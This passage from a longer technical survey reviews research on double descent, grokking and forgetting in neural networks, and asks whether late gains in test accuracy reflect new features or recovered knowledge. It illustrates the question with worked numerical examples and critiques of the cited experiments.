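| Best penalty | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.06 |

With this penalty, the regression is the Bayes predictor when the true weights are drawn at random with the right average length. An extra example can't make a Bayes predictor worse on average, so the average error never rises as examples are added.

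*Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) describes a proof by Nakkiran and others that the best penalty removes the peak in linear regression. It also describes experiments in which the best penalty reduced double descent in image networks. But Yilmaz and Heckel found that test error can fall twice as the strength of the penalty changes, so someone tuning the penalty might stop at the worse of two minima.

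Early stopping works almost as well as the best penalty in the regression example. With 1,000 training examples, stopping gradient descent at the best moment gives an error of about 0.098, compared with 0.095 for the penalty. In Nakkiran and colleagues' deep networks, early stopping removed most, but not all, of the peaks in error that appear as model size increases.

### Whether double descent matters in practice

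In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent matters little in practice because these remedies are already routine. They note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size. They see little value in explaining the curve on its own, and more in using it to test broader theories of deep learning.

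They do credit double descent with some useful results. Heckel and Yilmaz's work on it led to guidelines for giving layers different learning rates, and attempts to explain it produced the effective-parameter count for neural networks. It also made researchers reconsider memorisation, the bias-variance trade-off, and benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly but still predicts well on new data.

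Their argument is about how often people encounter the curve. Even if nobody saw a peak in practice, it would still be useful to know whether a network that has started to overfit is also learning something.

### One network trained for longer

Most of the evidence for smoother fitting compares finished networks of different sizes. When one network trains for longer, its number of weights stays the same, so any smoothing has to come from the training itself. This is possible in principle, because the linear classifier that Soudry and colleagues studied can keep improving its boundary after it gets every training example right, even though its features don't change.

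In linear regression, however, longer training has the opposite effect. Gradient descent from zero fits more of the noise along every direction, so the effective number of parameters only grows. In the two-feature example from the previous section, it equals $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the fitted shares of the two features:

| Steps | 16 | 80 | 670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
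| Error on new data | 3.23 | 3.83 | 3.06 |

The error falls a second time while the model becomes more sensitive to noise, so plotting error against effective parameters doesn't recover a U-shaped curve here. The improvement comes entirely from learning the slow feature. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) lists several explanations for epoch-wise double descent, and these also depend on features or parts of the model that differ in scale or learning speed.

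It is unclear whether deep networks become less sensitive to noise late in training, since the two measurements of variance in the previous section gave nearly opposite results.

Jeffares and colleagues tracked effective parameters during single training runs that showed grokking, a late rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training set. They used a polynomial regression task and a digit-classification task with unusually large starting weights. In both, the effective parameter counts for training and test inputs moved apart as test error continued to improve. This fits the idea that predictions on new inputs became smoother, but it doesn't show what made them smoother. With normal starting weights, the digit network reached a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000, without grokking.

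A lower effective count wouldn't rule out new features either. If the cat-and-dog network learned a good feature for ear shape late in training, its answer for a new cat would depend on what many training cats have in common, and a single wrong label would matter less. The count could therefore fall because the network had learned a new feature. If smoothing alone were responsible, the second descent should mostly restore correct answers that the network gave before it began to overfit.

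## Whether the late gains are new or recovered knowledge

If the second descent happens because networks learn some features slowly, and not just because their fit becomes smoother, many of the test images they start to classify correctly late in training should be ones they had never classified correctly before. In *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, Stern and Weinshall (2024) compared image networks' answers to the same test images at different epochs and found that most of the late gains were new.

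### Counting forgotten and learned examples

Stern and Weinshall compare a network at epoch $e$ with the same network at the last epoch, $E$. Let $\mathrm{acc}(e)$ be its accuracy at epoch $e$, the share of test examples it gets right. The forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test examples it gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at epoch $E$. The learned fraction $L_e$ is the share it gets wrong at epoch $e$ but right at epoch $E$.

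The examples that the network gets right at both times make up a share $\mathrm{acc}(e) - F_e$ of the test set. Counting back from the end of training, the same share is $\mathrm{acc}(E) - L_e$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\mathrm{acc}(E) = \mathrm{acc}(e) + L_e - F_e.$$

For example, suppose a network gets 700 of 1,000 test images right at epoch $e$. By the end of training it has forgotten 80 of them and learned 100 others:

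| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at epoch $e$ | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Wrong at epoch $e$ | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Here $F_e = 0.08$ and $L_e = 0.10$, so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The test error curve shows only a small improvement, but the network now gets 80 images wrong that it used to get right. Stern and Weinshall call this local overfitting, meaning that a network gets worse on some kinds of input even if its overall test error does not rise. Ordinary overfitting occurs when $F_e$ is larger than $L_e$.

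Under Stern and Weinshall's definition, any $F_e$ above zero can count as local overfitting. This condition is easy to meet because two networks with the same accuracy rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so the size of $F_e$ matters more than whether it is zero. The word "local" also implies that the forgotten examples have something in common, but $F_e$ counts them whether or not they do. Stern and Weinshall left describing these examples to future work.

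### Double descent with noisy labels

To tell recovered answers from new ones, we need to compare three points in training: the first minimum in test error, the peak, and the end. Suppose a network gets 600 of 1,000 test images right at the first minimum, 500 at the peak and 620 at the end. Perhaps the 100 images it lost all come back, and it learns 20 new ones. Or perhaps none of them come back, and it learns 120 new ones. The two cases differ in how many of the right answers at each point are also right at the end:

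| | First minimum | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 500 | 620 |
| Also right at the end, if the lost images come back | 600 | 500 | 620 |
| Also right at the end, if they don't | 500 | 500 | 620 |

The number of images the network classifies correctly both at a given point in training and at the end dips along with accuracy if the network later regains the images it lost, but never falls if it doesn't.

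Stern and Weinshall plotted both quantities for two runs with clear double descent. A follow-up paper, *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks* (Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall, 2024), identifies the datasets as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers switched 20% of the training labels in each dataset to another class at random, kept the test labels correct, and trained for 200 epochs.

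In both runs, accuracy rose, fell and rose again. The share of images that the network classified correctly both at a given point in training and at the end dipped much less. The large gap between the two curves during the overfitting phase consisted of images that the network had learned early and got wrong at the end. Stern and Weinshall report that the network had previously misclassified most of the images it gained in the second descent.

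Similarly, in the two-feature regression example, the second descent comes from the slow feature, while the damage to the fast one remains.

The network did recover some lost images, since the second curve still dipped a little, but the size of the dip gives only a minimum for how many. If the network recovered 40 lost images but had also learned 40 others during the overfitting phase and kept them, the two groups would cancel and the curve would stay flat. The second group would also be interesting, because those would be lasting gains made while test error was rising.

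The learning rate is a bigger worry. In the runs with noisy labels, it fell over 40 epochs and then jumped back to 0.1, for five cycles. Snapshot ensembling deliberately uses the same kind of jump to move a network from one solution to another. The network at epoch 200 may therefore be partly a different solution from the network at the first minimum, and different solutions get different images right even if neither is better. This would increase both $F_e$ and $L_e$, and make late gains look newer than they are. The jumps can't explain double descent in general, because Nakkiran and colleagues found it under several learning-rate schedules. Repeating the comparison with a steadily falling learning rate would give a more reliable estimate of how many late gains are new.

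### Which training examples the network fits late

Stern and Weinshall also examined the training examples that the network had not yet fitted well during the second descent. At each epoch, they took the examples with a loss above a fixed threshold and subtracted the number with wrong labels from the number with correct ones. The difference was mostly positive, and they conclude that most of the examples fitted late have correct labels.

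This is less surprising than it sounds, because 80% of the labels were correct to begin with. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 40,000 had correct labels and 10,000 had wrong ones. If 5% of the correctly labelled images and 15% of the mislabelled ones still have a high loss, that leaves 2,000 correctly labelled images and 1,500 mislabelled ones to fit. The difference is positive, even though a mislabelled image is three times as likely to be among those left.

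Still, the number of correctly labelled images is what matters for explaining the second descent. If 2,000 of them remain, gradient descent still has useful examples to learn from, whatever else it fits. But the network may not learn anything general from them. For example, it can memorise a correctly labelled but odd photograph of a cat without getting better at recognising other cats.

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) give the most recent version of the argument in *Forget Me Not*. They conclude that epoch-wise double descent happens because a network learns hard general patterns from correctly labelled examples at the same time as it learns irrelevant features from mislabelled ones. This is close to Heckel and Yilmaz's account of fast and slow features, but it comes from real networks instead of linear regression. The evidence for the cause is indirect, since Stern et al. observed which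 examples remained and did not change them. A more direct test would be to remove the correctly labelled examples that the network fits last, retrain it, and see whether the second descent disappears.

### Forgetting without added noise

Epoch-wise double descent rarely appears when the labels are mostly correct, but networks still forget some test examples. Stern and Weinshall trained networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks included convolutional designs (ResNets and ConvNeXt), a Transformer (ViT) and a hybrid of the two (MaxViT). They also varied the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Every network forgot some test examples, even when its test accuracy never fell, but forgetting was weaker than with noisy labels.

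The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet runs without added noise had no jumps in the learning rate, so the jumps can't be the only cause of forgetting.

Larger networks had larger forget fractions. On ImageNet, the small, base and large versions of ConvNeXt ended with accuracies of 83.2%, 83.3% and 82.9%, but the large version had forgotten the most. Since the final accuracies were nearly the same, the large network must have either been more accurate at the earlier epoch or learned more afterwards. Classical theory predicts that larger networks overfit more, and that may have happened here without showing in the final accuracy.

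Forgetting also increased with less training data. Stern and Weinshall trained ResNet18s on between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-100, and the forget fraction over the first 50 epochs was by far the largest at 10%, or 50 images per class. This result is harder to interpret, because $F_e$ can never exceed the final error. A network trained on so few images makes many more mistakes at the end, so more of its test images can count as forgotten. A fairer measure would be the share of final mistakes that the network had once classified correctly. In the example with 1,000 images, that share is 80 out of 280, or 29%. The ConvNeXt comparison doesn't have this problem, because the three networks made about the same number of final mistakes.

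### Could the changes be chance?

Some test images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a tiny change in the weights can flip the network's answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are like this, and the network has an even chance of classifying each one correctly at any epoch. It will classify about 50 of them correctly at epoch $e$ and incorrectly at the end, and about 50 the other way around. These images alone will make $F_e$ and $L_e$ about 0.05 each, although the network has neither forgotten nor learned anything.

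These flips cancel in the formula for final accuracy, so they can't produce a second descent, but they can make late gains look new. If an image's answer at each epoch is an independent draw with probability $p$ of being right, then an image that is wrong at the peak and right at the end has a $1-p$ chance of also having been wrong at the first minimum. With $p = 0.5$, half of such gains look new, and with $p = 0.3$, 70% do. So even if most late gains look new, many of them could be flips.

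In the first of two checks on data without added noise, Stern and Weinshall took the images that the network misclassified at the end of training and counted the epochs in which it had classified each one correctly. A large fraction had been classified correctly in more than 50 of the 200 epochs. Random guessing among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 would be right in about two epochs, so lucky guesses can't explain this. But an image with an even chance of being classified correctly would be right in about 100 epochs, so the check does not rule out that these images were near a decision boundary.

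They then looked at the last epoch at which the network got each of these images right. For a large fraction of the images, this epoch fell within a span of about 50 epochs, whereas they would have expected random forgetting to be spread out. They take this as a sign that the network forgot a group of similar images around the same time.

Random flips would not be spread evenly, though. An image that flips at random until training ends was probably right at some point in the last few epochs. In the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet runs, the learning rate also followed a cosine curve, falling to 15% of its starting value by epoch 150 of 200 and to 2% by epoch 180. As the weights stop moving, predictions for images near a decision boundary stop changing, and many would end up fixed on the wrong answer over the same few dozen epochs. Chance could therefore produce a cluster late in training, but a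 cluster well before the learning rate became small would be better evidence of real forgetting.

Two other checks would better distinguish the explanations. The first is to average the network's predictions over several neighbouring epochs before comparing them, which would remove most of the rapid flips. The second is to train several networks from different starting weights and count the images that most of them forget. Combining earlier checkpoints' predictions with the final network's improves accuracy, which is some indirect evidence that the forgotten answers were more than luck.

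### Forgetting training examples

Repeated runs have already helped researchers understand a related kind of forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) studied training examples instead of test examples. They checked each example whenever it came up in a training batch, and they define a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong between one check and the next. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again.

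Unforgettable examples made up a smaller share of the training set in harder datasets, falling from 91.7% in MNIST to 31.3% in CIFAR-10 and 7.6% in CIFAR-100. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the most forgotten examples were the mislabelled ones, and no mislabelled example was unforgettable. The same images were forgotten less often when they kept their original labels.

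Toneva and colleagues tested in two ways whether forgetting was due to chance. In one, they trained a copy of the network with the same gradients in shuffled order, so that each weight changed by a realistic amount but at random. The copy forgot each example at most twice. This control is fairly weak, because a network that changes at random never learns to classify well, so it can't show how often a well-trained network switches between right and wrong answers by chance on difficult images.

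The comparison between runs is more convincing. The number of forgetting events per example had an average correlation of 89.2% between networks with different random seeds, so which examples a network forgets depends mostly on the examples themselves. Networks also tended to misclassify frequently forgotten examples by a wide margin when they forgot them, which we would not expect if those images were only just crossing a decision boundary in every run.

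These results don't carry over directly to test examples. Gradient descent corrects a network's errors on the training examples every epoch, so a network that can fit its whole training set eventually relearns most of what it forgets, but it gets no such correction on test images. The two measures also count different things, since an image that flips from right to wrong ten times but is right at the end has ten forgetting events and adds nothing to $F_e$.

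One of Toneva and colleagues' experiments bears on the second descent. They removed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, starting with the least forgotten, and a new network trained on the rest did about as well on the test set. Removing images at random made test accuracy drop quickly. The often-forgotten images therefore seem to contain much of the useful information, although some of the most forgotten ones did harm, perhaps because their labels were wrong. Often-forgotten images also tended to be learned later, with a moderate correlation of 0.56. These results make it more plausible that fitting correctly labelled examples late in training improves a network's answers on new images.

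### New answers without new features

Suppose that most of the late gains really are new. The network could still have got them without forming any new features, as a linear model shows. Take a model with one fast and one slow feature, which are both part of the input from the start, and two photographs of cats. A positive score means "cat". Once training has fitted the fast feature completely and a share $s$ of the slow one, the scores are:

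| | Score | At $s = 0$ | At $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | $1 - 1.5s$ | right | wrong |
| Second cat | $-1 + 1.5s$ | wrong | right |

Both answers change when $s$ reaches two thirds. At the learning speed of the weak direction in the early-stopping example, this takes about 980 steps. Classifying the second cat correctly is a new gain, but training only gave more weight to an existing feature. The final layer of a deep network could do the same.

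The example of the first cat shows that a network can forget for reasons other than fitting noise. If learning the slow feature corrects 100 photographs and spoils 80, the network classifies 20 more correctly overall, even though $F_e$ is 0.08. Some of what Stern and Weinshall call local overfitting, especially on data without added noise, could be a side effect of learning a feature that improves overall accuracy.

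Stern and colleagues analyse forgetting in deep linear networks. Because these networks learn strong directions first, the analysis predicts that, other things being equal, they forget an image sooner if it consists mostly of strong directions.

To see whether this is relevant to deep networks, they compared a deep network trained on CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They gave the linear classifier more and more principal components, starting with the strongest, instead of training it for longer. Early in training, about a sixth of the images that the deep network would later forget were also forgotten by the linear classifier. They describe the overlap as significant, and they got similar results when they replaced the pixels with features from other trained networks. How much a sixth means depends on how many images the linear classifier forgets overall. If it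 forgets a sixth of the whole test set, we would expect the same overlap by chance.

A smoother fit could also produce new correct answers. At the first minimum, a network may misclassify a photograph of a cat because of a few unusual images in its training set. If it later depends less on individual examples, it could classify that photograph correctly for the first time. New correct answers therefore count against the simplest smoothing account, in which the second descent mostly restores old ones, but they don't rule out smoothing.

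Conversely, a network may recover a correct answer by using a new feature. It might first recognise a cat in an image by the colour of its fur, misclassify the image while fitting wrong labels, and later recognise the cat by the shape of its ears. The image would count as recovered even though the feature is new. Researchers therefore have to measure the features themselves to find out whether useful ones form during or after overfitting.

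## Whether internal features improve after the training set is fitted

Researchers measure a network's features separately from its final layer by freezing the features at a checkpoint and training a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. In the notation of the first section, this keeps $\phi$ and replaces $u$.

### Fitting a fresh final layer

Suppose a network goes through double descent, with a test accuracy of 80% at the first minimum in test error, 70% at the peak and 82% at the end. Probes fitted at the same three points could give very different pictures of its features. These numbers are made up:

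| | First minimum | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| Probe accuracy if the features keep improving | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Probe accuracy if the features stay equally useful | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Probe accuracy if the features get worse and recover | 82% | 74% | 84% |

Chou and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with label noise for 4,000 epochs, closely following Nakkiran and colleagues, and saved 200 checkpoints. They then fitted linear probes to the network's features across the overfitting phase. Measured against the correct labels, the probes were more accurate than the network's own final layer on both training and test images. The probes' accuracy stayed flat while the network's test accuracy fell, so the features stayed equally useful to a well-fitted linear classifier during this phase.

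The size of the probe's lead is harder to interpret. If the probe was also trained on correct labels, some of its lead came from information that the network's final layer lacked. This problem doesn't affect the flat curve, which only compares the probe's results across epochs.

Two other measures of the features got worse over the same epochs. The first, the critical dimension, is the smallest number of random directions the features can be projected onto while the classes stay linearly separable at least half the time. It rose, so the classes had become harder to separate. The second compares how similar the features are for images of the same class and for images of different classes. It fell, which means that a new final layer would learn more slowly at first.

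Chou and colleagues conclude that the features deteriorated. But they define deterioration as a fall in probe accuracy together with a rise in critical dimension, and here probe accuracy only levelled off. The results fit better with the milder reading that the features still held the same information about the classes, but in a form that was harder to use.

During the second descent, the features of the training images came to match the noisy labels better than the correct ones. Chou and colleagues take this to mean that wrong labels increasingly controlled how the final layer changed. This interpretation may be true, but it doesn't explain why test accuracy was rising at the time. Without label noise, both the double descent and these warning signs disappeared.

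Stephenson and Lee's replacement final layer, described earlier, works much like a probe, and its test error had no peak either. Both experiments suggest that much of the extra test error at the peak comes from the final layer.

A probe can also overfit, which can make its results misleading. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) describes probes on the features of three image networks pretrained on ImageNet. With 40% label noise, a probe with default settings did up to 36 percentage points worse than one that used only some of the principal components of the same features. A probe that used all the components, with a well-tuned penalty on large weights, did better still. Someone who used the default probe on noisy labels could therefore underestimate the quality of the features.

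### How label noise affects features in networks of different sizes

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compares features across network sizes instead of training times. It uses information imbalance, which measures whether images that are close together in one set of features are also close in another. Each of the $N$ images has a nearest neighbour in the first set, and that neighbour has a rank by distance from the image in the second. The imbalance is the average rank multiplied by $2/N$. With 1,000 images, an average rank of 5 gives 0.01, which means the two sets are nearly equivalent at short distances. An average rank of 500, about what would be expected by chance, gives 1.

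Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. When two networks of the same size started from different random weights, the imbalance between their features followed a double descent as size increased, much like test error. In very wide networks, this imbalance fell towards zero. Features learned from clean and moderately noisy labels also became nearly equivalent. The networks trained on noisy labels still had higher test error, and they lost information between the last hidden layer and the output scores. The researchers conclude that label noise mainly harms the final layer.

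However, in very wide networks with a single hidden layer, the features learned from clean labels also became nearly equivalent to random ones. Label noise may have done little harm to the features partly because training had barely changed them.

Fitting only noise did make features worse. Umar and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels, then used the networks' features to train a classifier on the true digit labels. That classifier did worse than one trained on random features.

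### Correct and wrong labels inside one network

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed how a network handles correctly labelled and mislabelled images over a very long training run. They trained three fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The networks had six, four and two hidden layers. The largest went through three phases:

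| Epochs | What the network fits | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Correct labels only | Falls |
| 100–7,000 | Wrong labels as well | Rises |
| 7,000–100,000 | The remaining loss on wrong labels, which falls slightly | Falls again |

The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest, but had no second descent. The middle network's test loss levelled off, and the smallest network's rose. By the end, all three had fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting the whole training set is not enough to cause a second descent. The curves show test loss, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so some of the largest network's late improvement could also come from better-calibrated confidence.

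To look for a difference inside the networks, Kubo and colleagues compared images of the same kind with correct and wrong labels. For example, they took all the training images of frogs labelled "frog" and averaged the outputs of each unit in a layer, which gives a list of numbers $a$. Frogs with other labels gave a second list, $b$. The cosine similarity of the two lists is

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

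The cosine similarity between two lists of average outputs is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no active units in common. Suppose a layer has three units, and frogs with the correct label give average outputs of 4, 1 and 0. If mislabelled frogs give 3, 1 and 1, the similarity is 0.95. If they later give 1, 1 and 4, it drops to 0.29. Kubo and colleagues averaged this similarity over all ten classes for each hidden layer.

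The similarity fell during training, most in the layers closest to the output. In the largest network, the decline began around epoch 1,000, when the network started to quickly fit the wrong labels, long before the second descent began at epoch 7,000. In the smallest network, the decline began around epoch 30,000 and stayed small.

Kubo and colleagues suggest that this separation lets one part of a network fit wrong labels while another part handles the general patterns. That could explain why the smallest network only overfitted. But the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well as the largest and still had no second descent, so separation alone can't cause one.

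Fitting the wrong labels also makes some separation between features unavoidable, because the final layer can give two frog images different labels only if their features differ. This happens whether or not the separation helps on new images.

Test images showed a similar pattern in the two larger networks. Correctly classified images had features close to those of correctly labelled training images, and misclassified images had features closer to those of mislabelled training images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kubo and colleagues grouped the test images by whether the network classified them correctly. The final layer computes the classification directly from the last layer of features, so the two groups were bound to differ in those features.

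*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) compares networks of different widths. According to Kubo and colleagues, it reports the opposite for a small fully connected network, where mislabelled images lay close to correctly labelled ones of the same kind. The two groups were more separated in larger convolutional networks, and Kubo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to network size.

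They also found one unit in the largest network's second hidden layer whose output became more than ten times the typical output of the others. It grew large at about the time the second descent began. Its output depended on what an image showed, not on the image's training label. They propose that this unit compresses the general patterns into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to fit wrong labels.

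Very large outputs also appeared in the smaller networks, but only shortly before epoch 1,000,000. Those networks might have had a second descent with more training, or the large outputs might be unrelated to the second descent. Setting the unit's output to zero and measuring test error again would directly test whether the second descent depends on that output.

### Shape and texture

An image network can recognise a cat by its outline or by the texture of its fur. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* examines how the balance between shape and texture changes during training. The researchers compared how units in the last convolutional layer responded to pairs of pictures that shared only shapes or only textures. A unit that responds similarly to two pictures with only their shapes in common probably encodes shape, so the researchers could estimate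 how much of the layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture.

They took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for 1,000 epochs:

| Epochs | Test error | Correlation of test error with shape bias | Correlation of test error with texture bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | Falls | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| 12–41 | Rises | 0.77 | −0.80 |
| 41–1,000 | Falls again | −0.03 | 0.12 |

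During the overfitting phase, the network relied more on shape and less on texture as its test error rose. This relationship disappeared once the second descent began.

The result depends heavily on the settings. At 60% label noise, the correlation with shape over the first two phases was −0.56 instead of positive, and another network design showed almost no correlation. Without label noise, the shape bias still fell, rose and fell again, even though test error did not follow this pattern. So the features change while a network overfits, but the measure shows only what kind they are, not how useful they are. The researchers doubt that shape and texture directly cause double descent.

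### Grokking without wrong labels

Grokking is a simpler case than double descent because it can happen when every label is correct. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), after training small transformers on arithmetic with remainders. The networks soon got nearly all their training examples right but did badly on held-out examples. Much later in training, with no new data, they began to get the held-out examples right as well.

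*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with multiplication modulo 97. A small transformer trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. Over eight runs, it took an average of 5,100 steps to answer 95% of the other pairs correctly.

Modular addition is easier to analyse because researchers know what a general solution can look like. It works like a clock: five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. A network can represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles. For addition modulo $p$, this gives features such as

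$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p$ go around the circle. Pairs with the same answer always give this feature the same value, so it also works for pairs that the network never saw in training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to add modulo 113 using a few Fourier frequencies. They then tracked two modified losses during training, one calculated using only the parts of the network's output at those frequencies and the other with those parts removed. If the network is building a general solution, the first loss should fall, and the second should rise as the network relies less on memorised answers.

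They found that the general circuit, the group of weights that carries out this calculation, formed while the ordinary training loss was almost flat. Test accuracy therefore rose suddenly only after a gradual change inside the network. This is the clearest evidence that a network can keep building useful features after it has fitted its training set. But the method requires someone to know which features to look for, and nobody has a comparable formula for a task like recognising a cat.

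More general measures also show gradual change. Golwala divided the average squared distance between the centres of different classes in the second-to-last layer by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. For pairs outside the training set, this ratio rose to 2.5 times its baseline an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%. Test accuracy may already have been rising when the ratio reached that level, since 95% is near the end of the rise. In a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the gap was 14,800 steps, though Golwala ran it only once.

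Chou and colleagues measured critical dimension, which falls as features improve, in three tasks that show grokking. For test examples, between 5% and 50% of the total fall came before test accuracy started to rise. Some of that early fall happened before the networks had fitted their training sets, so not all of it is evidence of learning after fitting. Meanwhile, the final layer changed in ways that favoured the training examples, and this bias faded as the features improved.

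Chou and colleagues found a different pattern of grokking when they repeated a known experiment in which a network learns handwritten digits from only 1,000 images and starts with unusually large weights. Before test accuracy rose, probe accuracy fell and critical dimension increased, so early training was damaging the features. The network ended at about 80% accuracy, well below what a simpler method can reach. Grokking did not occur with normal starting weights and more images. A late rise in test accuracy can therefore follow either a slow build-up of good features or a recovery from early damage.

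### New features while the loss hardly changes

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested whether features can improve while the training loss is nearly constant and well above zero. They trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, using 768 pairs for training and 193 for testing. They chose the training settings and a stretch of 7,500 steps in advance, then ran the experiment 20 times with new starting weights and new training sets.

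During those steps, training accuracy stayed at 100% in every run, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Yet test accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also found that the share of variation in the hidden layer that depended only on the sum $a+b$ grew from about 2% to 11.5%.

Training loss can stay level while the network's internal features change, because it depends only on the network's average confidence in the correct answers on the training pairs. In these runs the loss was about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the correct answer. If the other 30 answers share the remaining 78% equally, each gets less than 3%, so the correct answer is still the network's top choice.

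A probe fitted using only the training pairs reached 90% test accuracy by step 6,500 in every run, while the network's own final layer took between 9,631 and 11,665 steps. The features could therefore support this accuracy at least 3,000 steps before the network reached it.

Probes can also lag behind the network. In transformers learning to add modulo 113, the same kind of probe reached 50% accuracy about 1,200 steps later than the network. The probe gave equal weight to all 56 possible frequencies, but the features used only 7 to 13 of them. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the probe to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it was ahead of the network in all ten runs. Low probe accuracy may therefore be due only to the choice of probe.

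Rising probe accuracy doesn't always mean that a network has gained a feature it lacked. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that, for some specially constructed starting weights, accuracy can rise late in training while the loss stays nearly constant. In one of their proofs, the hidden layer can represent every possible function of the two numbers from the start. The probe improves because training changes how strong the features are relative to each other, so fitting the probe produces a better classifier.

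The experiments used an unusual optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights and also moves them a fixed distance at each step, however small the gradient is. With a more ordinary update for the hidden layers of deeper networks, test accuracy still rose late, but the training loss fell at the same time. The results show that a flat training loss doesn't prove that learning has stopped, but they don't show how often learning continues after the loss flattens in ordinary training.

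### A later collapse

Useful features may not last if training continues. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) took two networks that showed grokking and trained them for much longer than usual. The first learned to classify digits from 1,000 MNIST images, without weight decay (a technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step). Its test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Chance accuracy is 10%, so the network still retained something useful.

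The second network, a small transformer that learned modular addition, also lost its test accuracy after grokking. The training data had not changed in either case.

Prakash and Martin examined the strongest pattern in the first layer of the digit network. It looked like noise at first, a smooth ring when test accuracy was highest, and an 8 after accuracy collapsed. They take the resemblance to a digit as a sign that the network had begun to memorise individual training examples.

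They also shuffled the weights within each layer and looked for directions that were still much stronger than expected from random weights. These appeared around the time of the collapse. With weight decay, a few still appeared, but test accuracy dropped only slightly, so their presence alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a network loses.

The digit network also used large starting weights and few images, much like the case in which Chou and colleagues found early damage to the features, so its collapse may be weak evidence about ordinary training. The modular addition result is harder to dismiss on those grounds. If the general circuit itself broke down there, a probe should lose accuracy along with the network, so a probe that stayed accurate would mean the fault was in the final layer.

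### One explanation for grokking and double descent

Davies and colleagues propose in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) that both phenomena arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. In Kubo and colleagues' summary, the two may differ in whether a network learns its rules of thumb early or late.

This matches the earlier account of double descent, in which networks learn some features quickly and others slowly. Grokking would then be like double descent without the first descent, because modular addition has no simple pattern to learn early. The network memorises the training examples first, and test accuracy stays low until it learns the general rule.

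The evidence from modular addition fits well. Researchers can identify the slow pattern there and watch it form before test accuracy rises.

For image networks, the evidence is much weaker. Nobody has identified the slow pattern independently of the test error curve it is supposed to explain, and if the late fall in test error is the only sign that a pattern is slow, the explanation is circular. Chou and colleagues also found that features improved gradually before grokking, but probe accuracy stayed flat during the overfitting phase of double descent. A slow pattern could still have been forming during that phase if the network was losing other useful information at the same rate, because the two changes would cancel out in the probe accuracy.

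Kubo and colleagues also object that learning speeds alone can't explain why a network does well on new images while it still fits the wrong labels, a case of benign overfitting. A useful pattern that is learned slowly might improve many answers, but something must also keep the memorised labels from spoiling them. In modular addition with correct labels, the network can drop its memorised answers because the general rule gives the same ones, but with wrong labels it has to keep them to continue fitting the training set.

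A better test would fit separate probes for particular properties of an image, such as ear shape or fur colour, at every stage of training. The probes would need correct labels for each property and enough tuning to avoid overfitting. If some probes became more accurate while the network's test error rose, that would be direct evidence that the network was still learning useful features as it overfitted.

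## Whether forgotten knowledge can be recovered

By the end of training, image networks get some test images wrong that they got right at an earlier epoch. One way to recover this knowledge is to use old checkpoints alongside the final network. Another is to train a new network to give both the old and the new answers. The final weights may also still contain the knowledge, even though the network no longer uses it.

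Only tests of the final weights can show whether overfitting destroys knowledge or just hides it. Stern and Weinshall instead tested the use of old checkpoints and later, with other colleagues, trained new networks. Most tests of final weights come from research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task and then another.

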